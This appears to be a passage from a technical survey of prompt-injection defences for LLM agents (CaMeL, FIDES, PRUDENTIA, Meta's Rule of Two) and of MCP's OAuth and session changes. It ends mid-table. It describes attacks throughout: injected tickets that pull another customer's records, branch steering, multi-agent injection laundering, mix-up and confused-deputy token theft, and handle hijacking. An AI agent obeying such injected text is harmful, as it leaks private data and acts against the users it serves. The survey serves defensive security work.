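Developers train models to give commands in a tool's output less authority than the user's request. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) reports the effect of extra training on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The test used the easiest tasks in AgentDojo, which simulates office, banking, travel and Slack tools and hides injections in the data they return. Attacks succeeded 4.24% of the time before this training and 0.91% after. A second stage, which taught the model to prefer better responses over worse ones, brought the rate to zero.

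A low attack success rate can also mean that the model is too weak to carry out the attacker's task. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on a version of AgentDojo. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite succeeded 2.1% of the time, but the model completed only 28% of ordinary tasks. GPT-4.1 completed 78% of ordinary tasks, and attacks on it succeeded 36.1% of the time.

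Filters change the text that the agent's model reads without changing the model itself. One type uses a separate model to delete suspicious instructions from a tool's output, so an attacker has to get instructions past two models. Simpler methods mark the untrusted text or repeat the user's request after it.

Attackers have defeated both trained models and filters by adapting to them, as Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*.

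### Designs that expect the model to fail

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, recommend building agents that stay safe even when an attacker fools the model. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any harmful action. They describe six patterns, each of which makes the agent less general:

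| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through tool results |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any data | Change the content of a call, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
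| Dual LLM | One model plans and calls tools, and another reads untrusted text | Change the values that the second model extracts |
| Code-then-execute | The planning model writes a whole program in advance | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the first step, before the deletion |

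For a customer-service chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest the action selector or context minimisation. It might only send a link to the customer's last order or point to the password settings. The support assistant is closer to their email assistant, because an employee gives the instructions and strangers write much of the text it reads. For that case they suggest plan-then-execute, dual LLM or code-then-execute.

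### CaMeL and the fraudster's ticket

Debenedetti and colleagues presented Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which follows the code-then-execute pattern, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues describe how CaMeL's parts fit together in *CaMeLoT* (2026).

Suppose the employee asks the assistant to find the account behind ticket 4821 and reply about the double charge. The privileged model receives this request and the tool descriptions, but not the ticket. It writes a complete program in a restricted form of Python, roughly like this:

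```
ticket  = read_ticket("4821")
address = quarantined_model("Find the customer's email address", ticket)
account = find_account(address)
reply   = quarantined_model("Draft a reply about the charge", ticket, account)
send_reply(ticket.author, reply)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It stores each result in a variable without showing it to the privileged model. When the program needs something from the ticket's text, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model that has no tools. This model can return an address or a draft, but it can't call `find_account` or send instructions to the privileged model.

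The interpreter also labels every value with its sources and the people who may read it. CaMeL's developers call these labels capabilities, though they differ from Hardy's capabilities, which gave their holder the right to use a file. Before each tool call, a policy written by the company or its developers checks the tool, the arguments and their labels, then allows or refuses the call.

Suppose a fraudster wrote ticket 4821, and its text asks for another customer's details. The text can't add a call, because the privileged model finished the program before the interpreter opened the ticket. But it can cause the quarantined model to return the other customer's address, which the program then passes to `find_account`. If support staff may look up any customer, the call goes through and fetches the wrong record.

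The interpreter can use the labels to block the next call, `send_reply`. Support staff and the fraudster are allowed to read the ticket, while support staff and the other customer are allowed to read the account record. The draft reply draws on both, so only support staff may read it. If the policy lets `send_reply` deliver text only to people allowed to read it, the interpreter blocks the reply to the fraudster. Without such a policy, the program would send it.

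The same policy blocks some useful replies. A genuine customer who has lost access to an old mailbox may write from a new address. The policy cannot distinguish this customer from the fraudster, so an employee has to check the case.

The assistant also can no longer handle an open-ended request such as "do whatever this ticket asks". The customer might want a refund, a new delivery address or an explanation, but the program contains only the steps the privileged model wrote in advance. It can include branches for common requests, but it can't add a step after reading the ticket.

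### FIDES: labels on everything the agent reads

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which lets the agent choose its next step as it goes. FIDES is based on an established security technique that tracks where data comes from and restricts where it can go.

Each piece of data has an integrity label and a confidentiality label. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from untrusted data is untrusted. The confidentiality label can list the people who may read the data. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D another, a summary of both gets the intersection of the two lists:

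{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

*SPA* (2026), which presents a later design for agents that persist across requests, explains that the planning model's context also has labels, which combine the labels of everything the model has read. After the model reads one untrusted email, its whole context is untrusted, and a policy can refuse any consequential call, such as a payment.

FIDES therefore hides untrusted results in variables and shows the planning model only their names. The model can pass a variable to a tool or ask a quarantined model about it. Unlike CaMeL's privileged model, it can also open the variable, but its context then becomes untrusted.

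Some tasks require giving the planning model information from untrusted text. In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, an assistant checks three emails for a meeting request and creates a calendar event if it finds one. FIDES can limit the quarantined model's output to yes or no, which is all the planning model needs. A policy may accept this output because one bit is unlikely to carry an injection. The quarantined model then extracts the date and participants into another variable, which goes straight to the calendar tool.

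Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. The first allows a consequential call only if both the decision to make it and its arguments are trusted, though a variant can exempt some arguments, such as the text of a message. The second allows the agent to send data only to people who may read it. In Kolluri and colleagues' version, a tool that sends data can run if it satisfies either policy.

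That choice could let the agent send the reply to the fraudster. The planning model decided to call `send_reply` without reading the ticket, so the decision counts as trusted even though the reply contains the wrong customer's record. The support department would need to enforce the second policy on every reply.

### A rule about combining abilities

Companies can also reduce the risk without labels by limiting which abilities an agent has at the same time. For example, Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) warns against combining private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out in one agent.

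Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned this warning into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes the state of a system or communicates externally.

The last property is broader than Willison's because it also covers harmful actions that send no data out, such as deleting records. If an agent needs all three properties, Meta requires human approval or another reliable check.

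The support assistant, which has all three, can't restrict itself to trusted senders. Without access to accounts, it could answer only general questions. The remaining option is to have an employee approve each reply, which works only if the employee notices when a reply describes someone else's account. Meta acknowledges that users may confirm warnings blindly, and describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

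An agent may change its set of abilities during a session. For example, it could search the web, then permanently lose external communication before it opens internal systems. Meta illustrates the rule with hypothetical agents and reports no attack tests. The rule is easier to apply than FIDES but less precise. It treats every reply as dangerous, while FIDES's labels can allow a reply that contains only the recipient's own data.

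### Security and completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026), which introduces a rival defence, reports a result for CaMeL on the same tasks, from an adapted run of CaMeL's released software. Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among several cooperating agents, each protected by CaMeL. They also measured completed tasks on AssetOpsBench, which covers industrial equipment.

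Kolluri and colleagues built PRUDENTIA, a successor to FIDES, and tested it on WASP, where an agent browses simulated GitLab and Reddit sites. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen and tested it on OSWorld, a set of everyday computer tasks.

| Design and model | Benchmark | Successful attacks | Completed tasks |
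|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES, GPT-4o | AgentDojo | 152 without, 0 with | 84% without, 50% with |
| CaMeL, adapted by a rival | AgentDojo | 0 of 629 with | 29 of 97 with |
| CaMeL on each agent, average of five models | Multi-agent AgentDojo (attacks), AssetOpsBench (tasks) | 12.9% without, 0.2% with | 21.6 points lower with |
| PRUDENTIA, o4-mini | WASP, GitLab | 25.0% without, 0% with | 64.6% without, 72.9% with |
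| PRUDENTIA, o4-mini | WASP, Reddit | 52.8% without, 0% with | 36.1% without, 63.9% with |
| CaMeL for screens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | OSWorld | Two tailored attacks succeeded | 109 without, 31 of these with, on the first attempt |

The FIDES percentages are averages over AgentDojo's four environments, and its attack counts exclude cases that the benchmark misjudged. Task completion fell from 75% to 59% in the office environment, but from 98.8% to 52.5% in banking. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies are meant to prevent. Without policy checks, FIDES completed more tasks, but 21 attacks succeeded, about as many as with a simpler defence that disables tools the task doesn't need.

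CaMeL completed 30% of ordinary tasks in the adapted run, compared with 61% for SecureClaw. This probably understates CaMeL's best performance, because a rival's developers have little reason to tune it. CaMeL also needs a description of each tool's output format, since the privileged model must write code to handle results it hasn't seen. When Peters-Gill and colleagues added these descriptions in their test on AssetOpsBench, the performance loss from using CaMeL fell to 13.4 percentage points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

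PRUDENTIA improved task completion on WASP because injected text often distracted the undefended agent. But WASP's only user tasks were to post a comment or upvote a post, so the agent never needed information from untrusted text. This is the easiest case for such a design, so the result provides little evidence of how well it would handle support tickets.

Foerster and colleagues report that their design retained up to 57% of a frontier model's performance on OSWorld, but this counts a task as completed if any of five attempts succeeded. On the first attempt, the figure was 28%.

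Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons overstate the drawbacks of the defences. The undefended agent in a benchmark can take any action, whereas many real agents ask a person before each consequential one. They therefore counted the tasks that agents completed without asking anyone. On AgentDojo with the model o3-mini, an ordinary agent that sought approval for every consequential action completed 24.3% of tasks without asking, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 59.1% for PRUDENTIA.

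PRUDENTIA does better partly because the planning model is given the policies and can avoid breaking them. PRUDENTIA can also let the user vouch for a piece of data instead of approving each later action. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten separate calls. But if the user overlooks an injection in the email, PRUDENTIA will treat the injection as trusted.

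These designs also use more tokens and slow the agent down. In Foerster and colleagues' tests, CaMeL used about 1.9 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. An adapted version of FIDES used about 30 times as many, because it sent the planning model the full history at every step. The 2026 survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* concludes that the delay makes existing information-flow methods impractical for agents that must respond quickly.

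The measured benefit of these designs can be small for the newest models. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' test, without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks and Claude Fable 5 fell for 1.5%. A company using such models may give up completed tasks to prevent attacks that would mostly fail anyway. But Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that their benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, and that adaptive attackers in other tests have succeeded against every frontier model covered. The case for these designs therefore depends on how much harm a single successful attack could do and how often an attacker can try.

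### Attacks that get around the plan

An agent that follows a fixed plan can still act on false data. Foerster and colleagues call one such attack branch steering, in which false information makes the agent take a harmful branch that already exists in its program. For example, a web agent's program may include a step for closing cookie notices, so an attacker can make an advertisement look like a cookie notice. The agent clicks it and lands on the attacker's site without departing from its plan. Foerster and colleagues tried cross-checking the screen against the page's code and asking a second model, but attacks still succeeded.

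Passing work between agents can also turn untrusted data into an instruction. In a demonstration by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a coordinating agent asked a database agent for information on job applicants, then told a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague. Each agent ran CaMeL separately. A malicious instruction in the database ended up in the summary, which the coordinating agent included in its message to the notification agent. The notification agent's privileged model treated the whole message as its user's request, so it also emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

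The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted values through separate channels. The interpreter rejects any instruction to another agent that depends on a tool's output. This stopped every remaining attack in the paper's benchmark but lowered task completion on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 points on average.

The software that tracks labels can also mislabel data. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) presents a mathematical model of such agents, with a proof that changes to untrusted data cannot affect any value treated as trusted. According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, CaMeL's interpreter doesn't fully meet this standard, because it can leave a variable labelled as trusted even when an untrusted condition determined its value.

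CaMeLoT, Nikolaou and colleagues' extension of CaMeL, checks the whole program before the first tool call. If a company requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network, CaMeL detects a missing approval only when it reaches that step, perhaps after a long investigation. CaMeLoT searches the program's possible paths for one that breaks the rule and prompts the privileged model to repair the plan. Because it simplifies loops, it may reject some safe programs.

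CaMeL and FIDES do not protect against tool poisoning, because both rely on tool descriptions being trustworthy. A company that uses either design still has to control which servers its agents connect to.

### Microsoft's first releases

In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES as an experimental feature to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) explains that developers label their data sources and state which data each tool may accept. When a tool call breaks a policy, the framework can block it or ask a person to approve it.

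By default, the framework treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. If a developer forgets to label the tool that reads tickets, the framework will treat a fraudster's text in a ticket as trusted. Microsoft has asked users whether unlabelled data should be untrusted instead. That would be safer, but it would block more calls until developers had labelled all their tools.

Microsoft has also tested ways to send labels over MCP. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes putting them in the protocol's existing metadata fields, so clients without label support still work. GitHub's MCP server can now label content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private ones as private and trusted. GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent, has experimental support for these labels.

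With these labels, a policy can stop the attack that Invariant Labs demonstrated in 2025. After the agent reads a stranger's issue and private code, its context is both untrusted and private, so the policy blocks it from posting publicly. The agent can still work without interruption if it uses only public or only private repositories. But labelling by repository is imprecise. If an employee copies a customer's message into a private repository, the server will label the message as trusted.

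Copilot CLI's support covers only some of the GitHub server's tools and no other servers. Microsoft has published a gateway that adds labels for servers without them, but someone has to write the labelling code for each tool and write or choose a policy. Microsoft plans to work with the MCP community on a proposal to add labels and policies to the protocol. Even then, clients would need to decide which servers' labels to believe, because a hostile server could label its own output as trusted.

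## June 2025 to July 2026: the OAuth flow for tool servers

OAuth limits which servers an assistant can call and with what permissions, while labels and fixed plans limit what it does with untrusted text. The MCP project revised the OAuth part of its protocol three times between June 2025 and July 2026.

The 18 June 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol made protected tool servers OAuth resource servers, according to the protocol's changelog. This let a separate authorization server handle sign-in and issue tokens, as Parecki had proposed in April. The November 2025 revision gave clients a new way to identify themselves. It also let them request more permissions during a task (Auth0, *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update*, 2026). The July 2026 revision tightened several checks and removed protocol sessions (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*).

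The table shows what each check prevents and when MCP introduced it. RFC numbers refer to published internet standards.

| Check | What it prevents | Introduced |
|---|---|---|
| 401 response that points to metadata | Clients guessing where to get a token | June 2025 |
| Resource metadata (RFC 9728) | Sign-in at an authorization server that the tool server does not use | June 2025 |
| Authorization server discovery | One authorization server posing as another | March 2025, with a stricter issuer rule in July 2026 |
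| Client registration | Codes going to an address that the client never listed | March 2025, with metadata documents from November 2025 |
| PKCE | Use of an intercepted code | March 2025 |
| Resource parameter (RFC 8707) | One token working at several services | June 2025 |
| Issuer validation (RFC 9207) | A client sending a code to the wrong authorization server | July 2026 |
| Audience check | A server accepting a token meant for another server | June 2025 |

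Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that none of the July changes was new to OAuth. They matter more in MCP because one client may connect to many tool servers, each with its own authorization server, and an attacker may run one of them.

### From a refused request to an access token

Suppose a support employee asks the assistant to read the company's refund policy, which is on a file server that the assistant has never used. The client has no token, so it sends the request without one. The server refuses with HTTP status 401 and gives the address of its metadata. It should also name the scope that the request needs, here `files:read`.

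If the response does not include the metadata address, the client checks two standard locations on the server, a fallback that the Model Context Protocol project adopted in November 2025. If the scope is missing, the client requests every scope that the metadata lists. According to the November specification, this is because a general-purpose client usually lacks the information about a service that it would need to choose. The employee may then be asked to approve much more access than reading one policy requires.

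The resource metadata file names at least one authorization server. The tool server's operator writes this file, so a hostile operator can put any address in it, including one inside the company's network. A client running on a company server might then fetch an internal page for the attacker, an attack called server-side request forgery. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* advises clients to block private network addresses and require encrypted connections when they fetch such files.

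Next, the client fetches the authorization server's description, which lists the addresses for signing in and for exchanging a code for a token. The description also contains an issuer, a web address that identifies the server. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026), this issuer must exactly match the one the client used to look up the description. If `attacker.example` publishes a description that gives `honest.example` as its issuer, the client must reject it. The underlying standard already required this check, as Lauber (2026) notes in *Recommend Issuer (iss) Parameter in MCP Auth Responses*, but some clients may not have enforced it.

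Once the client has an identifier, it sends the employee's browser to the authorization server with a request containing the scope, the scrambled PKCE secret and a `resource` parameter set to the file server's address. After the employee signs in and approves access, the browser returns to the client with a one-time code.

PKCE still protects this code from interception. According to Dissanayaka, the November 2025 revision introduced the requirement to hash the secret with SHA-256. The client must also stop if the authorization server does not advertise PKCE support, because the server might not check the secret.

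The `resource` parameter names the server where the client will use the token, so that the authorization server can set the token's audience. According to the June 2025 changelog, its purpose is to prevent malicious servers from obtaining access tokens. Clients must send it even to authorization servers that don't support it.

An attacker can also steal the returning code through a mix-up attack. In this attack, the client has recorded the attacker's authorization server as the one it is using, but the browser has taken the employee to a legitimate one. The employee signs in normally, and the client sends the legitimate server's code to the attacker. PKCE doesn't prevent this, because the client sends the secret along with the code.

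In *RFC 9207*, Meyer zu Selhausen and Fett specified a countermeasure in which the authorization server includes its issuer, as the `iss` parameter, in the response that carries the code. The client compares `iss` with the issuer it recorded before opening the browser, and discards the code if they differ. In another OAuth defence, the client uses a separate return address for each authorization server. Lauber explains that this is incompatible with the way MCP now prefers to identify clients, which relies on a fixed list of return addresses.

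The July 2026 revision requires clients to check `iss` but only recommends that authorization servers send it. A client must reject a response that omits `iss` if the server has advertised the parameter, but otherwise proceeds without it. In a mix-up attack, the attacker's server can choose not to advertise `iss`, so the defence works only if the honest server sends it. The Model Context Protocol maintainers expect to make sending it mandatory in a future revision.

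The client exchanges the code for an access token and repeats its original request with the token attached. It must also attach the token to every later request. For each request, the file server must check that the token is valid and that its audience is the file server.

Access tokens should expire quickly, so the client may also receive a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens without the user signing in again. The authorization server handles each exchange and can reject it after the employee leaves the company.

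### Three ways to identify a client

The authorization server must identify the application requesting access so that it can name the application on the consent page and send authorization codes only to that application's own return addresses. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) ranks three methods for identifying applications, which the table lists in order of preference.

| Method | Source of the identifier | What the authorization server keeps | Best suited to |
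|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-registration | An administrator or developer registers the client in advance | A record of each approved client | Assistants and servers that a company already knows |
| Client ID Metadata Document | The client's developer publishes a file, and its web address is the identifier | At most a cached copy of the file | Clients and servers with no earlier relationship |
| Dynamic Client Registration | The client registers itself | A record of every client that registers | Older authorization servers |

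A company with one approved assistant can register it in advance and reject everything else, but the developer of a public assistant can't register it in advance with every tool server a customer might want to use.

Dynamic registration solved that problem in March 2025, but it requires the authorization server to run an open registration service and store a record even for a client that connects only once. Auth0's *Client ID Metadata Documents Are the Future of MCP Client Registration* (2025) calls the method complex and costly to operate. The July 2026 revision deprecated it, and the Model Context Protocol maintainers intend to remove it in a future version. Their deprecation policy rules out removal before July 2027.

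With a metadata document, the client's developer publishes a file such as this one:

```
{
  "client_id": "https://assistant.example/client.json",
  "client_name": "Support Assistant",
  "redirect_uris": ["http://localhost:3000/callback"]
}
```

The authorization server fetches the file, checks that `client_id` exactly matches the file's address, and sends authorization codes only to the return addresses listed in the file. Trust therefore depends on the domain, and Parecki (2025) explains that anyone who trusts `example.com` can trust a client whose file is hosted there. The server can accept files from any domain or only from an approved list. It must also guard against server-side request forgery, because it fetches an address that a stranger supplied.

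The domain gives less assurance for desktop applications. The support assistant runs on a laptop, so its return address is on that laptop. Another program there could present the assistant's identifier, listen at the same address and receive the code. The consent page would show the real assistant's name, and PKCE would not help because the impostor started the sign-in and has the secret. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* acknowledges that metadata documents cannot prevent this by themselves. It recommends a warning on the consent page when all of a client's return addresses are local, but genuine desktop assistants will trigger it too. A client on a web server can protect itself better by publishing a public key in its metadata document and proving that it holds the matching private key.

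The July revision also requires clients to record which issuer provided their registered credentials, and to register again if a tool server changes its authorization server. According to Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening*, this prevents the replay of credentials against the wrong authorization server. A client that identifies itself with the address of a metadata document doesn't have to register again, because the address is public and isn't tied to one authorization server.

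A metadata document identifies an application but does not authenticate a particular agent. If ten support employees run the same assistant, all ten copies present the same identifier. The access token can show which employee approved access, but not which of that employee's agents is using the token.

### Tokens stop at the tool server

The file server may need to call another system, such as the cloud service that stores the documents. MCP forbids the simplest design, which is to forward the employee's token (called token passthrough). Instead, the file server can act as an OAuth client and obtain a separate token for the storage service.

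Passthrough works only if the storage service accepts a token that the employee's client also holds. The client could then bypass the file server's rate limits and other checks by calling the storage service directly. The MCP project's security guidance also warns that forwarded requests may be logged under the wrong party at the storage service. If the file server forwards tokens without checking them, someone with a stolen token can use it to extract data.

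A file server can comply with the ban without identifying the employee to the storage service. If it uses one shared key for all its storage requests, it forwards no token.

MCP has another rule for proxy servers, which connect MCP clients to a third-party service. A proxy often uses one fixed client identifier at that service for all its MCP clients. This can create a confused deputy even when no model is involved.

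Suppose an employee has connected the assistant to a calendar service through such a proxy. The calendar's authorization server stores the employee's approval in a browser cookie, under the proxy's identifier. An attacker registers another client with the proxy and gets the employee to open a link that starts a sign-in for that client. Because the request carries the proxy's identifier and the cookie, the authorization server skips its consent page. The proxy then sends the attacker's client an authorization code for the employee's access.

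The other checks do not stop this attack, because the attacker's client is registered, has its own PKCE secret and receives a token with the right audience. The proxy must therefore show its own consent page before it sends the employee to the calendar service. The page must name the client, the permissions and the return address, and the proxy must record approval separately for each user and client.

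The *Authorization Security Considerations* page states this rule only for dynamically registered clients, but an attacker could just as easily publish a metadata document. The *Security Best Practices* page is broader and tells proxies to keep a list of the client identifiers each user has approved.

### Asking for more permission during a task

Once the assistant has read the refund policy, the employee asks it to save a letter to the customer on the same file server. The client's token has only the scope `files:read`. When the client calls `save_file`, the server refuses with status 403, which means that the token is valid but does not permit the action:

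```
403 Forbidden
error="insufficient_scope", scope="files:write"
```

The client combines the scopes it has already requested with the one in the response:

{files:read} ∪ {files:write} = {files:read, files:write}

It then sends the employee back to the authorization server to approve both scopes, receives a new token, and tries the call again. MCP calls this step-up authorization.

The client requests both scopes because the new token replaces the old one. In *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*, Soormally, an engineer at the API software company WunderGraph, describes testing an example client from MCP's official TypeScript library that requested only the new scope. The server had separate scopes for reading and changing employee data. When the client tried to make a change, it requested `employees:write` and lost `employees:read`. The next read failed, so the client requested `employees:read`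 and lost `employees:write`. This cycle repeated endlessly, and the browser opened for approval each time.

The November 2025 text had recommended that a server list the client's existing permissions in the 403 response along with the new one. But the MCP project's own security guidance told servers to name only the permissions the operation needed, and a server that followed this advice could trigger the loop. Soormally argued that servers should describe the operation and clients should keep track of their accumulated scopes. The July 2026 revision adopted this division of responsibility.

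Combining the scopes prevents the loop but conflicts with least privilege. The employee needed write access for one letter, but the new token lets the assistant write wherever `files:write` applies until the token expires, and a refresh token may extend that period. If the assistant then reads a malicious ticket, the text could lead it to overwrite files, which the original token would not have allowed. Servers are supposed to accept tokens with reduced scopes, but the step-up procedure never has the client give up a permission after using it.

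The accumulated set can include scopes that the client requested but never received. If the authorization server refuses `files:delete`, a client that follows the procedure literally will request it again at the next step-up. The security guidance advises clients to remember recent refusals so that they don't repeat the requests.

Step-up is still better than requesting every permission at the start, because a broad initial token gives the same access from the first call, even if the task never needs it. The specification recommends combining scopes but doesn't require it, so a client could also keep the read-only token for ordinary calls and use a separate, short-lived token for writing. This would limit how long the client can write, though the employee might have to approve write access more often.

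The approval page may also interrupt an attack. If a fraudster's ticket leads an assistant with a read-only token to try to change a file, the employee will see an unexpected request for write access. But the page is not required to show why the assistant made the call, and an employee who routinely approves such requests may approve this one too. Dissanayaka describes step-up as "still human-clicked OAuth stretched over an autonomous caller".

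The procedure also depends on client support. *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope*, a bug report on the code editor Cursor's forum, describes a client that displayed the error but offered no way to approve the extra scope during the session. The user apparently had to log out and approve everything again. Users of such a client have a reason to grant broad access from the start.

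### The removal of sessions

Before July 2026, a client and server began with a handshake. A remote server could then assign a session identifier, which the client repeated in later requests. Vaswani (2026) explains in *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28* that the handshake was mandatory but developers could choose whether to use an identifier. A server could use the identifier to keep track of a shopping cart, a browser window or a half-written reply.

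The July revision removed both the handshake and the identifier. The main practical benefit was easier scaling. A company can run several copies of a server and send each request to any of them, according to Model Context Protocol's release candidate announcement (2026).

In *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*, Alexander (2026) proposed removing sessions, arguing that they had never had a consistent meaning. ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, while most desktop applications kept one from launch until exit. A reply saved in a session could therefore disappear before the next call, or become available in an unrelated conversation.

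Servers that need to keep state between calls now use handles. For example, a `create_draft` tool might return the handle `drf_7k2q`, which the model then passes to `edit_draft` and `send_draft`. The protocol treats the handle as an ordinary argument. A server can no longer vary its tool list by session, but it can still do so by token.

Some security researchers argue that this moves security duties to server developers. Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri of Akamai, which sells security services, warned in *The New MCP Specification* that an attacker could guess predictable handles and take over other users' workflows. Kale (2026) argued in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that an attacker who reads or plants a handle through prompt injection has a valid credential.

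Session identifiers did not reliably separate users either. Clients already had to send a token with every request, and the MCP project's guidance forbids servers to use sessions for authentication, but some software fell short of this. Alexander cites MCP's official Python library, whose session manager matched requests to sessions by identifier alone, so any other authenticated user who obtained an identifier could take over the session.

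A handle need not be a credential. Alexander recommends that servers with authentication check on every call whether the caller may use the handle. Knowing a handle is then not enough to use it, just as knowing a Google Doc's address is not enough to open it. An attacker who copied `drf_7k2q` from a chat log would also need the employee's token. Kale's claim applies to servers that omit this check or have no authentication. For the latter, Alexander recommends handles with at least 128 bits of randomness and a limited lifetime, because anyone who holds one can use it.

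Kale proposes validating handles on every request, but this doesn't stop every prompt injection. If a fraudster's ticket leads the assistant to send one of the employee's own drafts, the check passes because the handle belongs to the right person. The old protocol had the same weakness, since an injection could choose the ticket number in an ordinary call.

Few open-source servers appear to have relied on sessions. Alexander reports a survey in which a language model classified 1,000 randomly selected repositories. In 90.0% of them, the application code did not refer to the session identifier, and another 6.3% contained only connection code. The remaining repositories stored application data by session (2.5% of the total), were proxies or gateways that used the identifier for routing (0.7%), or tied authentication data to it (0.5%). The survey weights abandoned and popular projects equally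 and leaves out companies' private servers.

Zavodchik and colleagues' stronger argument is that handles require each developer to check ownership in every tool that accepts one, whereas the maintainers of a shared library can fix a flaw in its session handling for everyone who updates. MCP's advice on handles also isn't binding. Asana's 2025 exposure came from a similar failure to separate customers' data.

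Under the July revision, a server that pauses a call to ask the user something can give the client a record of its progress, which the client returns with the user's answer. A dishonest client could alter that record, so the server must also verify it. Zavodchik and colleagues note that the specification warns developers to do this but does not prescribe a method. The MCP maintainers also removed the request that lists background tasks, because they could not restrict it safely without sessions.

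Developers therefore have some new work, but they already had to check each caller. The revision also lets a server ask the user for input only while it is handling a client request. It deprecates sampling, the feature with the highest attack success rate in Maloyan and Namiot's tests, though sampling will continue to work for at least a year. Servers can still use an older protocol version that has sessions, and the revision doesn't protect those servers from session hijacking.

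### What the flow leaves out

Authorisation remains optional, so a remote server can follow the July 2026 revision and still accept calls from anyone who can reach it. The flow does not cover local servers that communicate over standard input and output, so MCP adds no scope, audience or expiry date to a database key in an employee's configuration file.

The security guidance has separate rules for installing local servers. A client that offers one-click installation must show the full command it will run and ask for approval. The guidance also recommends running the server in a sandbox with few privileges.

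Even a remote server that performs every check cannot determine from a valid token why the assistant made a call. The employee approves access once, and Dissanayaka notes that the assistant may use it hundreds of calls later in ways the employee did not foresee.

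## November 2025 to December 2026: access approved by the employer

In the ordinary OAuth flow, each employee approves each connection between an assistant and a tool server. If 500 employees use one assistant with the same 8 servers, the company needs 500 × 8 = 4,000 approvals. With three assistants each, it needs 12,000. When an employee who used all three leaves, someone may have to withdraw 24 approvals at eight services.

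The lack of a common policy is a bigger problem than the clicks. *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026) describes access under this model as "whatever each user authorized". One support employee may let the assistant change customer accounts while a colleague allows it only to read them, and the security team has no central record of either choice. *Implementing enterprise-managed MCP authorization in Keycloak* (Tabata and Obuchi, 2026) calls the result "OAuth sprawl".

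The company's identity provider can't supply that record. It signs the employee in to the assistant and to the ticket system, but the OAuth connection runs directly between those two applications. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) points out that this connection is invisible to the identity provider.

Employees can also connect the wrong account. If a support employee's browser is signed in to a personal file-storage account when the consent page opens, one click could connect that account to the work assistant, which might then save customers' letters there.

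Enterprise-Managed Authorization (EMA), an extension to MCP, moves the access decision to the identity provider. An administrator approves a server for a group of employees, whose assistants connect to it when the employees sign in. If one policy per server is enough, eight decisions replace the 4,000.

### From sign-in to access token

Suppose an administrator has approved the ticket server for the support department. When an employee opens the assistant, the client sends the browser to the identity provider. After the employee signs in, the client receives an identity assertion, a signed statement of who the user is (in OpenID Connect, an ID token). The client keeps it for the next step, as Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* explains.

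The client then sends the assertion back to the identity provider in exchange for an ID-JAG (Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant). The exchange follows RFC 8693, a standard for trading one token for another. In the request, the client names the ticket system's authorization server and can also specify the tool server and the scopes. The identity provider checks that it issued the assertion to this client, then applies the administrator's policy. It can refuse the request or grant fewer scopes than the client requested.

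Next, the client presents the ID-JAG to the ticket system's authorization server under RFC 7523, which lets a client use a signed statement instead of the one-time code from a consent page. The client also authenticates with its own credentials. The authorization server checks the ID-JAG, finds the employee's account and returns an access token. The client then calls the ticket server as in the ordinary flow.

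A JWT (JSON Web Token) is a set of named values, called claims, usually with a signature. In Parecki and colleagues' draft, every ID-JAG must contain the first seven claims below, and the last two are optional.

| Claim | Meaning | In the support example |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | The identity provider that issued it | `login.company.example` |
| `sub` | The employee | `U0194` |
| `aud` | The authorization server that may accept it | `auth.tickets.example` |
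| `client_id` | The client that may use it | `support-assistant` |
| `jti` | A unique identifier for this ID-JAG | `9e43f8` |
| `iat` | Time of issue | 09:00 |
| `exp` | Time of expiry | 09:05 |
| `resource` | The tool server | `mcp.tickets.example` |
| `scope` | The permissions granted | `tickets:read` |

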